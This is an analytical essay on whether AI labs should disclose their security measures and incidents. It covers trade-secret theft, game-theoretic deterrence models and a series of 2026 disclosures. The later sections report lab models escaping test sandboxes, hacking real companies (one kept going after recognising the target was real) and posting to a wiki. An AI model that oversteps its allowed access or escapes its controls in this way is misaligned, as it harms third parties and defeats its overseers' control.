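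On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

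The case is good evidence that an insider can get secrets past ordinary controls. It is weaker evidence about states, since the court did not find that Ding worked for one. But the ruling, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and it still went unnoticed for so long. A trained intelligence service could presumably do better. Ding also took designs for chips and data centres rather than Google's security plans. To take them, he needed to know or guess only one gap in the monitoring.

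### How much states probably know

Published assessments suggest that capable states could learn how a lab defends itself, but they contain little proof of how often states have done so. None of the estimates described earlier, including Anthropic's own, puts a lab at full SL4 security, the lowest level meant to stop leading intelligence agencies. A state that got into a lab's network could probably read its internal security documents.

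The best-known official accusations are that Chinese companies are distilling American models by sending questions to labs' public services. These accusations are not evidence either way about spies inside a lab's network. The government may know more than it has published, since the White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

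States can also learn about a lab's security through its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude from data centres in many regions, so some of their employees know something about how the machines that run it are protected. A state can try to recruit any of these employees, and Anthropic does not choose whom those companies hire.

What a recruit can pass on depends on their job. An engineer who requests access to the weights every week knows the approval procedure well but may not know where the decoys are. States therefore probably know a lab's general security design and daily procedures. They are less likely to know its current detection rules, which only a small team needs to see.

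### What reaches the public

The public does have a few sources. Most of the description of Google's controls above comes from the Ding indictment, because prosecutors in a trade secrets case have to show that the owner took reasonable steps to protect the information. Journalists are another source, and in 2024 they revealed a 2023 breach at OpenAI. But court records and news stories appear only after something has gone wrong and somebody has decided to talk about it. The public learns little from them about a lab that has had no known theft, or one whose thief was never caught.

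Secrecy also leaves other labs poorly informed. Strong security is expensive and slows research, so a lab may adopt it only if its competitors do too. A lab that cannot see its competitors' defences will suspect them of skimping on security, and it cannot easily prove that its own defences are better.

A reader commenting on *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* suggested that weak security could be useful as a "poor man's auditing agreement", because countries worried about a secret model could steal its weights and check whether it was dangerous. Only the government that stole the weights would learn the result.

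### Attackers without an inside source

The earlier example of ten secrets, with a 5 percent chance of detection per probe, shows how publication affects different attackers. Suppose a state has recruited an employee who knows seven of the ten secrets, and the lab then publishes six.

| Attacker | Chance of going unnoticed before publication | Chance after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal with no inside source | 60% | 81% |
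| State whose recruit already knew all six published facts | 86% | 86% |
| State whose recruit knew seven of the ten at random | 86% | 94% |

Publishing a lab's security design helps states little or not at all, as advocates of disclosure argue, but it helps criminals much more. Secrecy therefore keeps weaker attackers uninformed as well as the public, and those are the attackers that labs say they can stop. The risk from publishing depends on the rest of the lab's security, and is small if its defences would hold against criminals who know the design.

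Even a powerful state has a limited number of skilled hackers and recruiters. Suppose it has four teams, each team needs a year to find out how one lab works, and ten AI companies are worth stealing from. The state can study only four of them in the first year. If all ten publish their security designs, the teams can skip much of this work and start trying to break in. Published facts would also help the state check whether a recruit is telling the truth. The claim that states already know what labs would disclose is therefore most plausible for the few labs they most want to steal from, and less plausible for a smaller company that has only recently built a valuable model.

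Facts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, which intelligence agencies call the mosaic effect. A thief might want to trick whoever approves transfers of the weights at a lab with 2,000 employees. A job advert shows that the approvers belong to a team of 100. A conference programme shows that 30 of the team work in one city, and a blog post about an internal tool names the three who maintain it. None of these facts alone would identify the approvers, but together they cut the list from 2,000 names to three.

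A lab could use the mosaic effect to justify withholding almost anything, so it matters whether a fact narrows a thief's search. The names of an internal tool's maintainers narrow it, but the number of people who can approve a transfer does not.

### A dispute that outsiders could not settle

In November 2025, Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, published the challenge described earlier about whether Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered theft by its cloud providers. A breach of the standard would have been serious because, as GovAI explains, the policy then in force committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

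Much of the disagreement was about a footnote. The standard had originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it announced that its ASL-3 protections were in place. Outsiders could not tell whether those protections would have met the earlier wording, or how many people the new wording excluded. That number matters even if every employee is honest, because a hacker can take over an employee's account and use their access.

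Habryka thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in its providers' data centres, or access logs that the providers could not alter. Without these, a provider's staff might be able to get unmonitored access to a machine holding the weights by rerouting some network traffic or editing a log. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider stealing the weights worth the risk within a year. His complaint was less about this danger than about whether Anthropic was following its policy as written.

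Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who considered such a theft out of scope, doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve of stealing. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them, and cited a US government definition in support. He also argued that the main danger from models of that ability came from terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that theft by a cloud company would add little to that danger.

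Habryka estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while the people he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied he did not think thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the policy referred to access to the systems that process the weights, which many more people have. Karnofsky acknowledged the difference and said he did not know, "even after asking around", why Anthropic had worded it that way.

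This undercut his first answer. If a technician with access to the machines but no permission to use the weights is not a sophisticated insider, then the standard requires protection against that technician. Karnofsky guessed that such a theft would be quite difficult, but he was not confident. Jason Clinton, who had already replied in public for Anthropic, sent Habryka another short answer, partly off the record. Habryka remained sceptical, though he accepted that evidence about the providers' defences might also help attackers.

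Anthropic could have settled part of this in public at almost no risk by defining "insider" and giving a rough count of the people the definition covers, since a thief could not learn how to get in from either. Evidence on whether a technician could copy the weights would be riskier to publish because it would include details of the data centres, but an examiner could inspect those details and publish only a conclusion. Meanwhile, a state with a source at one of the cloud companies might already have known whether a technician could do it.

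Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on how the company chooses outside reviewers for its risk reports, what access they get and what the company may redact.

### Plans too vague to check

Habryka could at least compare Anthropic's standard with what he knew of its data centres. Other labs' published plans gave critics less detail to check. In 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed sensible themes for its "High" security standard but did not say which attackers the standard should stop. It left a stricter "Critical" standard for later. Google DeepMind's framework recommended security levels roughly in line with RAND's SL2 to SL4, but did not explain how the company would reach them or how anyone could check. Anthropic promised that its next standard, ASL-4, would protect against states, but had not yet specified the measures.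 All three companies also allowed themselves to do less if their competitors did not take similar precautions.

This vagueness is hard to explain as a security measure. A lab that names the attackers it plans for does reveal which ones it doesn't, but a capable state would probably guess that anyway. Commercial caution is a more likely reason, since a company can be caught breaking a precise promise. Some of the vagueness also reflects real uncertainty, and Karnofsky argued that it is hard to know years ahead which measures will reduce risk most.

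### The White House's unpublished framework

Governments can create the same problem when they oversee labs. In August 2026 the White House said it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of the most capable models, but did not plan to publish the details. Semafor reported that the government was asking labs to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. The framework covers what models can do rather than how labs protect them, but the arguments about secrecy are similar.

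Critics compared the government's secret testing of AI models to approving medicines by a secret method or testing cars for safety in secret. Outsiders who cannot see the process have little reason to trust that the government can evaluate the models competently. Semafor's columnist sympathised but thought there was not yet much to hide. In his view, AI testing is about as mature as aviation was in the 1920s, and nobody can certify a model as safe. The practical purpose of the testing was to give the government early notice of new abilities, which might be useful for attack as well as defence and which it would want to keep private anyway.

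This is a good reason to withhold what the tests find. If a model can break into a widely used system, the government should not announce it before the owners repair the flaw. It is a much weaker reason to withhold who runs the tests, what result would cause concern and what happens next. An immature method also needs outside criticism more than an established one. Some of the test questions should stay secret so that labs can't train their models to pass, but the labs were already taking part in the discussions, so their staff may know a good deal about the framework, and so may any state that has recruited one of them.

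### Which information the argument fits

The table applies the argument to the kinds of information a lab might withhold.

| Information | Would a capable state probably know it? | What would weaker attackers gain? | Whom does secrecy mostly keep uninformed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General design, such as two-person approval | Yes, from anyone who uses it | Little, if the design is sound | The public |
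| Which attackers the lab plans for, and who counts as an insider | Yes, or it could guess | Little | The public |
| How many systems lack a required control | In part | Some help in choosing a target | The public, and criminals to a lesser extent |
| Where those systems are, and other unrepaired flaws | Only with the right source | A great deal | Attackers |
| Detection rules and the location of decoys | Only with the right source, and only until they change | A great deal | Attackers |

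The argument works best for information that many employees need every day and that stays the same for years. It fails for details that few people know and the lab changes often, since a recruit who left six months ago can describe only the old ones. The public would also gain little from them, because hardly anyone could judge a list of alarm thresholds.

The number of systems that lack a required control is the hardest case. If several labs published this number, a criminal could compare the figures and start with the least protected lab.

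## Whether publicising strong security deters attackers or attracts them

A criminal who can compare labs may also leave the best-protected ones alone, which would give those labs a reason to publicise their security. Strategists call this deterrence by denial: discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it will probably fail or not be worth the effort. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation, such as prison or sanctions, which a lab needs a government to impose.

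### A model with two labs

Suppose an attacker tries to steal a lab's weights whenever the chance of success multiplied by the value of the weights exceeds the cost of trying. An attempt costs 10 and succeeds 5 percent of the time against a strong lab and 30 percent of the time against a weak one. An attacker who cannot tell the two apart has to use the average, 17.5 percent.

| Prize | Can the attacker tell the labs apart? | Expected gain from the strong lab | Expected gain from the weak lab | Whom does the attacker target? |
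|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | 5 | 30 | The weak lab |
| 100 | No | 17.5 | 17.5 | Both |
| 1,000 | Yes | 50 | 300 | Both |

When the prize is 100, the strong lab gains from disclosure if attackers believe it. A claim alone won't convince them, because the weak lab would make the same claim. Suppose a theft would cost the weak lab 100, so that an attack costs it 30 on average. The weak lab then gains from a lie that prevents the attack unless the expected penalty is more than 30. A fine of 300 would be too small if regulators caught only one liar in twenty, since the average penalty would be 15. The strong lab therefore needs evidence that a weak lab could not produce, such as an independent examiner's finding.

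Attackers who value the prize highly are much harder to deter. To deter one who values it at 1,000, the strong lab would have to cut the chance of success below 1 percent or raise the cost of an attempt above 50. A state that badly wants a leading model is probably this hard to deter. Deterrence also weakens as attacks get cheaper. If AI agents cut the cost of an attempt from 10 to 4, the strong lab becomes worth attacking even for a prize of 100.

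In *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009) analysed a fuller model of attacks on computer systems and also found that well-protected targets can deter attackers by signalling their strength, because attackers who want money prefer easier targets.

### What attackers can infer from silence

If strong labs can prove their strength, attackers may start to read silence as weakness. For example, suppose an attempt has a 2, 6, 9 or 30 percent chance of success, depending on which of four labs is attacked. Success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 10, so an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If no lab discloses anything, the attacker goes by the average of 11.75 percent and tries them all. The safest lab therefore proves its strength to avoid being attacked. The average for the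 other three is now 15 percent, so the next safest does the same, and then the third. Only the weakest lab is still silent, and the attacker can infer that it is weak. Economists call this unravelling.

Unravelling requires that strong labs can prove their security at little expense or risk, and that attackers know a strong lab would have done so. But a strong lab may keep quiet because an audit is expensive or because the evidence would help thieves. Silence can also protect every lab if most are strong. With the figures from the two-lab model, once more than four in five labs are strong, an attacker who can't tell them apart has on average less than a 10 percent chance of success and leaves them all alone. Proof from the strong labs would expose the weak ones without making the strong ones safer from this attacker.

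In some models, silence can even signal strength. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) gives an example in which the attacker values the target at 20 and has a one-in-three chance of success against a weak defender, but only one in five against a strong one. Secrecy has a cost for the defender, and honest disclosure has none. If an attack costs 4, the strong defender chooses secrecy in the first of two rounds to distinguish itself from the weak one. The attacker still attacks in that round, but leaves the strong defender alone in the second. If an attack costs 2, the attacker always attacks, and if it costs 8, the attacker never does, so neither kind of defender uses secrecy.

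Silence does not reliably signal strength if weak defenders also stay silent. In the model, when an attack costs 6, the weak defender stays silent a third of the time, so the attacker cannot be sure what silence means. For an AI lab, saying nothing is usually much cheaper than passing a demanding audit, so weak labs could easily do the same. Attackers therefore have little reason to take a lab's silence as a sign of strength, but they cannot safely treat it as a sign of weakness either.

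### When defenders should disclose and when they should hide

The theoretical case for publicity is strongest when the attacker already knows what the defender has to protect. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) summarises a model in which a defender divides resources among several targets and an attacker then picks one. The defender does better by announcing its plan, because it can always announce the one it would have chosen in secret, and it may find a better one that steers the attacker towards a less damaging target. This assumes that the defender has divided its resources sensibly. A defender that has left its most valuable assets unprotected would do better to keep its plan secret.

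Zhuang and Bier later studied defenders with private information. According to a summary of that work by Zhuang and colleagues, honest disclosure is best if the attacker already knows the defender's characteristics, such as how valuable its assets are and how well its defences work. If the attacker doesn't know them, secrecy or deception can be better. A defender may want to resemble one that is less worth attacking or, as in the example above, to distinguish itself from one that is more worth attacking. But Zhuang and colleagues found such cases relatively rare in their model, and much rarer than secrecy is in real life. They suspected this was partly because the model assumes perfectly rational players.

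Labs do have private information, including the abilities of models they have not released, so these results don't support a general rule of openness. Bier also listed several situations in which secrecy probably helps:

- **Some defences cannot be spread evenly.** An airline cannot put a fraction of an air marshal on every flight, so it is better not to reveal which flights have one. A lab with one specialist team for hunting intruders has the same reason to hide where that team is working.
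- **Attackers may not know which targets are valuable.** Visible protection can tell them, and decoys exploit the same uncertainty.
- **Some attackers prefer difficult targets.** Hackers take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, so better security can make a target more attractive to them.

A defender can also disclose only part of what it knows. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a ranger who knows where two rhinos are grazing but can guard only one pasture at a time. The ranger gives public interviews, choosing what to say by a rule that the poacher knows and can check afterwards. The statements don't reveal the guard's location, but they persuade the poacher that any rhinos are probably guarded. In this model, partial disclosure can deter attacks far better than silence. If every gain for the attacker is an equal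 loss for the defender, however, partial disclosure does not help and the defender should reveal nothing.

Labs and thieves are not exact opposites in this sense, because a failed attempt costs both of them money. A lab could imitate the ranger by promising to publish an examiner's overall verdict every year, good or bad, while withholding the details. Attackers would have more reason to believe a good verdict from that lab than from one that published only flattering results.

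### Telling attackers what is valuable

Announcing stronger security can lead attackers to value a model more, even as it lowers their expected chance of stealing it. Suppose an attacker values a new model at 100 and expects an 8 percent chance of stealing it, and the attack costs 10. The expected gain is 8, so the attack isn't worthwhile. The lab then announces that, because the model could help people make weapons, it has cut the chance of theft to 5 percent. If the attacker now values the model at 400, the expected gain rises to 20 and the attack becomes worthwhile.

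Anthropic disclosed this kind of information when it announced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, saying it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help with such weapons. However, it released the model at the same time, so anyone could test the model's abilities. OpenAI's post of August 2026 probably gave attackers more information, because it linked the company's stricter set-up to the possible hacking abilities of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI could have described the set-up without naming the model, but the public would then have found it harder to understand why the change was urgent.

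### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

In late 2001, the software company Oracle advertised its products with the slogan "Unbreakable". Its chief executive, Larry Ellison, said colleagues had warned him that every hacker in the world would attack the company. Ellison then reported that attacks on its website had risen tenfold, to 1,000 a day, without causing any interruption (Niccolai, 2001, *Oracle Chief Challenges Hackers*).

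Others at Oracle gave different figures. Seven weeks into the campaign, its marketing chief said attacks had risen from 3,000 to 30,000 a week (The Irish Times, *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers*). Two years later, its security chief, Mary Ann Davidson, said the rise was from 2,000 to 30,000 a week, but she was counting port scans, which check a computer for possible ways in and are not break-ins (Chapman, *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*). All three counts came from the company, which was using the attacks as publicity.

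The boast probably attracted attempts, but they were less dangerous than their number suggests. The marketing chief said most attackers were looking for flaws in Windows NT, while Oracle's site ran on Unix. Self-spreading programs such as Code Red and Nimda were also attacking Windows servers indiscriminately that year, so some of the increase might have happened without the campaign.

The slogan was false. The security researcher David Litchfield revealed one flaw in Oracle's products in December 2001, and at least seven others he had found that autumn were still unpatched in January, according to The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002). He found them while building a tool to scan Oracle software, so they are not evidence that the boast provoked him. Davidson replied that "Unbreakable" referred to 14 independent security evaluations the database had passed. Litchfield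 accepted this, but other specialists thought the slogan gave customers a false sense of security. One of them, David Dittrich, said he would rather Oracle boasted about a good auditing process.

A lab can publish the result of a security evaluation instead of claiming to be unbreakable. The result gives thieves who want money a reason to look elsewhere, and is less likely than the claim to provoke hackers who want to embarrass the lab. Even unskilled attempts can do harm, because staff have to sort through the extra alarms and may overlook a serious one.

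### Hidden and visible protection

An attacker who avoids one lab may choose another, which criminologists call displacement. The best evidence on how secrecy affects displacement comes from Lojack, a radio tracker hidden inside cars. When an owner reports a theft, the tracker can be activated remotely so that police can follow its signal. In American cities, any owner could buy one and nothing on the outside of the car revealed it, so thieves knew that some cars had trackers but not which ones.

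Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998) that the arrival of Lojack trackers was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in city centres. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that theft rates fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles. Other causes may have contributed to these falls, since crime rates were changing quickly at the time. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three trackers installed in city centres prevented about one theft a year. Owners who bought a tracker received less than a tenth of the total benefit, because it made thieves more cautious about every car.

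This happened even though only 1.5 to 2 percent of cars had the device, according to *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008). A tracker could lead police to the workshop where thieves took cars apart, and Lojack helped to break up 53 such workshops in Los Angeles. If 2 percent of cars carry trackers, a workshop that takes in 50 random stolen cars has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of receiving at least one car with a tracker.

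In Mexico, Ford installed the same device in certain models sold in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by about 22 a year, so roughly 18 percent of the reduction was displaced. His 2008 draft estimated that most of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere, which suggests that the estimate of displacement depends on the method, but in both versions visible protection pushed some thefts onto other owners.

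Displacement can also be too small to detect. After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish institutions around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell sharply nearby but did not change appreciably elsewhere. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined the study in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* and pointed out that police had moved from unprotected blocks to protected ones, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

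The closest equivalent to hidden trackers would be for a group of labs to announce that some members had installed a new kind of alarm, without saying which. Thieves would then have to be careful at every lab in the group. A few alarms would have much effect only if setting one off set the thief back more than a single failed attempt, just as criminals could lose a whole workshop because of one tracker. A lab could achieve this by sharing what it learned about the thief's tools with the other labs. However, there are far fewer leading labs than cars, and a state can study each one individually.

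### When one lab's disclosure harms another

In the two-lab model, displacement can leave the public worse off. Suppose the attacker can make only one attempt and the prize is 100. If the labs look the same, the attacker picks one at random, and the chance of a theft is 17.5 percent. If the strong lab proves its strength, it becomes safer, but the attacker goes straight to the weak lab and the chance of a theft rises to 30 percent.

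The result is different if the attacker has the resources to attack both labs. The expected number of thefts is then 0.35 when the labs look the same (0.05 + 0.30) and 0.30 when the strong lab has proved its strength. Cremonini and Nizovtsev's *Role of signaling in information warfare* also found, using a separate model, that signalling reduced the total loss from attacks. For AI labs, the effect of signalling depends largely on whether thieves have the money and people to attack several labs at once.

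Disclosure may also push the weak lab to improve. Bier's model predicts a "security race" among separate defenders, each trying to be a less attractive target than the others. She considered this wasteful because part of the spending only shifts attacks to other targets. That waste is less of a worry for AI labs, because the theft of a dangerous AI model would also harm people outside the company, and a lab that ignores this harm will spend too little on security. If the weak lab cut its figure from 30 percent to 9, the attacker in the model would attack neither lab.

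### Evidence from the labs

None of these studies measured attacks on AI labs. The decoy experiments described earlier used realistic computer networks, but participants were told which network to attack, so the experiments could not show whether a warning would have made attackers stay away or choose another target.

If the leading labs are at about SL3, as published estimates suggest, they might deter criminals but cannot yet credibly claim to be secure against the most capable states.

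Labs could collect better evidence themselves. A lab could count serious attempts to breach its security in the months before and after it described its defences publicly, then compare the change with that at a lab that had published nothing over the same months. Both labs would have to exclude routine scans, which made up at least some of Oracle's numbers. The comparison would miss any attempts the labs failed to detect, and those are most likely to come from the states they most want to deter.

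## What labs have chosen to tell about their security incidents

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI from a forum where employees discussed new work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public learned of the theft in July 2024 from a *New York Times* article based on two anonymous sources (reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024).

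OpenAI's executives told their staff about the theft at a meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to two sources, the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to the country's security, because they believed that the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to another state.

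That belief may have been right, but OpenAI did not ask the agencies best placed to check it. The other reason applies only to customers and partners, but others, such as labs with similar forums, could have used a warning. Staying silent also withheld nothing from the thief, who already had the material.

Some employees were worried, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed work on the safety of future AI. He sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said it was for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. The company said his security concerns had not led to his departure. He alluded to the breach on a podcast before the *Times* published the details.

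### Anthropic's leaks

In March 2026, Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search, including a draft post about Mythos, an unannounced model. Fortune (2026) asked a specialist to examine the files and told Anthropic, which then closed public access. Fortune explained that the company's publishing software made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic blamed human error in the settings.

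Days later, Anthropic accidentally included about 500,000 lines of internal source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool. It confirmed the leak when Fortune asked, but said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved and that it was "not a security breach". It was still an incident by the definition used here, because the safeguards that should have kept the code private failed. The label matters if a company promises to report breaches but decides for itself what counts as one.

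Outsiders knew about the exposed files before Anthropic did. Anthropic also learned from an outside tip that contractors had used an exposed key that spring to reach its models. A lab that discloses no incidents may therefore be hiding one, may have had none, or may not have noticed one.

### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

Later that year, labs' models broke into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking abilities. One set of incidents began at OpenAI and affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Another took place in tests run by Irregular, a firm that several labs pay to assess their models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a third set from its own tests.

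| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; those leading the response do not know the significance of the messages |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and staff connect them to the attack |
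| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its past tests, suspends its hacking tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and starts contacting the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about a similar incident |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | AISI reports its incidents; OpenAI discloses its part in those and in Irregular's |
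| By 7 August | Meta has disclosed an incident in Irregular's tests |
| By mid-August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report on the Hugging Face attack |
| 18 September | The *Wall Street Journal* reports three incidents involving Google's model, and Google confirms them |

The dates for OpenAI come mostly from its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI (2026) had written on 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed that OpenAI noticed first. OpenAI's own alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff did not realise their models had broken out again until Hugging Face's disclosure.

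OpenAI's August report also revealed the warning signs from late May, about six weeks before the attack. This is probably the most useful fact in the report for judging the company's security, because it shows that one team had seen part of the problem and that the people handling the July outage had not understood it.

News reports have tended to describe Irregular as the firm that alerted the labs. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) includes a statement from Irregular that it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July. Anthropic's dates show that the company found its incidents itself and told Irregular three days later, so the first warning came from Anthropic.

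### What the statements contained

The companies differed a good deal in how much they told.

| Statement | What the company told | What it withheld or did not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | What the intruder reached, how it responded, what users should do | Which model was behind the attack; whether the intruder took customer data |
| OpenAI, 21 July | Its responsibility, one model's name, an outline of events | How its models worked together; which internal controls had failed |
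| Anthropic, 30 July | How many tests it searched, which models were responsible, the harm in each incident | The victims' names; most of the transcripts |
| OpenAI, 4 August | Who had alerted it and when, the cause, the harm found so far | Which model broke into a website in Irregular's tests; how many tests anyone had checked |

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of the attack's discovery. The company said what it did not know, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. By late July it had published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed. Fortune noted that OpenAI's own update that week consisted of seven bullet points.

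Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was more detailed than OpenAI's first statement. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data, and had continued its attack after recognising that the system was real. It also listed checks that it and Irregular could have made beforehand. But Anthropic had an interest in how the incidents were perceived, and spent part of the post explaining how they differed from OpenAI's. It said it was in talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts.

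Meta said that one of its models had broken into a real company with the same name as a fictitious target, and that Irregular had incorrectly allowed the model to reach the internet. Google confirmed a similar incident. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the model had guessed passwords for websites "it thought were part of the test" (Kitson, 2026, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). She added that her team had contacted the affected organisations.

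In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping the incidents quiet for months. The incidents did happen in May, but Google had known about them for about seven weeks if Irregular's dates are right and Google had not found them earlier. Anthropic published its incidents six days after finding them, and OpenAI published its own six days after Irregular's warning.

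### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* said that the labs' disclosures all concerned one underlying issue, which the firm had fixed before the first disclosure. It said Irregular had waited to publish until after "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google did not comment until a month later. Further down, it said the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. A reader who noticed only the phrase "all relevant customers" would have concluded that the issue affected no labs beyond those that had already commented.

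Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, reported on 7 August that Irregular would not say whether the same fault had affected other labs. Irregular later said it had notified all the affected labs by then. A supplier has an understandable reason to let its customers speak first, but here Irregular's silence left the public with the wrong count of affected labs.

Irregular's account is also narrower than Anthropic's. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, in which an invented company's name matched a real web address. Anthropic reported three incidents in three different scenarios, only one of which involved a matching name. In another, its model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. All three involved an unintended internet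 connection, so "one underlying issue" fairly describes the connection but not everything the models did with it.

Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security specialist at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping a test offline is a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, was more sympathetic and thought the field probably needed new practices. Irregular said that such incidents had occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, and that test logs are full of attacks the model is supposed to make.

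Responsibility for the faulty set-up is harder to assign. Meta blamed the contractor, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and said it would handle the repairs as if it were responsible. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The labs' instructions to Irregular would help settle the question, but none of the public statements includes them.

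### One disclosure led to the next

Anthropic says it began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to a break-in. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

Routine spot checks would probably have missed all six. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including at least one of them, and Anthropic would have needed to read about 55,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. Few companies would do that much work without a reason to think there was something to find, and OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic that reason.

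Anthropic's discovery then led Irregular to investigate, and Irregular alerted OpenAI to an incident separate from the Hugging Face attack. Much of what the public knows about that summer therefore stems from Hugging Face's decision to publish before it knew who had attacked it.

A confidential warning between labs might have had the same effect, but OpenAI would have needed to know whom to warn. It had no reason to suspect a fault at one of Anthropic's suppliers, and its own models had escaped in a different way. By publishing, OpenAI reached a company that could use the information in a way OpenAI could not have predicted.

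The separate announcements also made the incidents harder to interpret, because the public spent the summer hearing about four labs independently losing control of their models rather than about one badly configured test environment. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the first would be evidence about the models' abilities, while the second is evidence about how suppliers are managed.

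The connection was partly public. Anthropic named Irregular on 30 July, and on 4 August OpenAI (2026) mentioned that the firm had told it about related incidents at other labs. The public still did not know how many labs were affected, or that Google was one of them. Irregular could have published a single notice describing the fault and the number of customers affected. Readers might have guessed the names because so few companies train leading models, but this would have embarrassed the customers rather than helped an attacker.

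ComplexDiscovery compared the disclosures from late July and early August and found several distinct failures, not one escape repeated at different labs. Not all of them can be attributed to Irregular. AISI, for example, had deliberately switched on internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had documented 19 actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models. OpenAI said its model accounted for two of them.

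### Incidents that a lab files under another name

In early September, outside researchers reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

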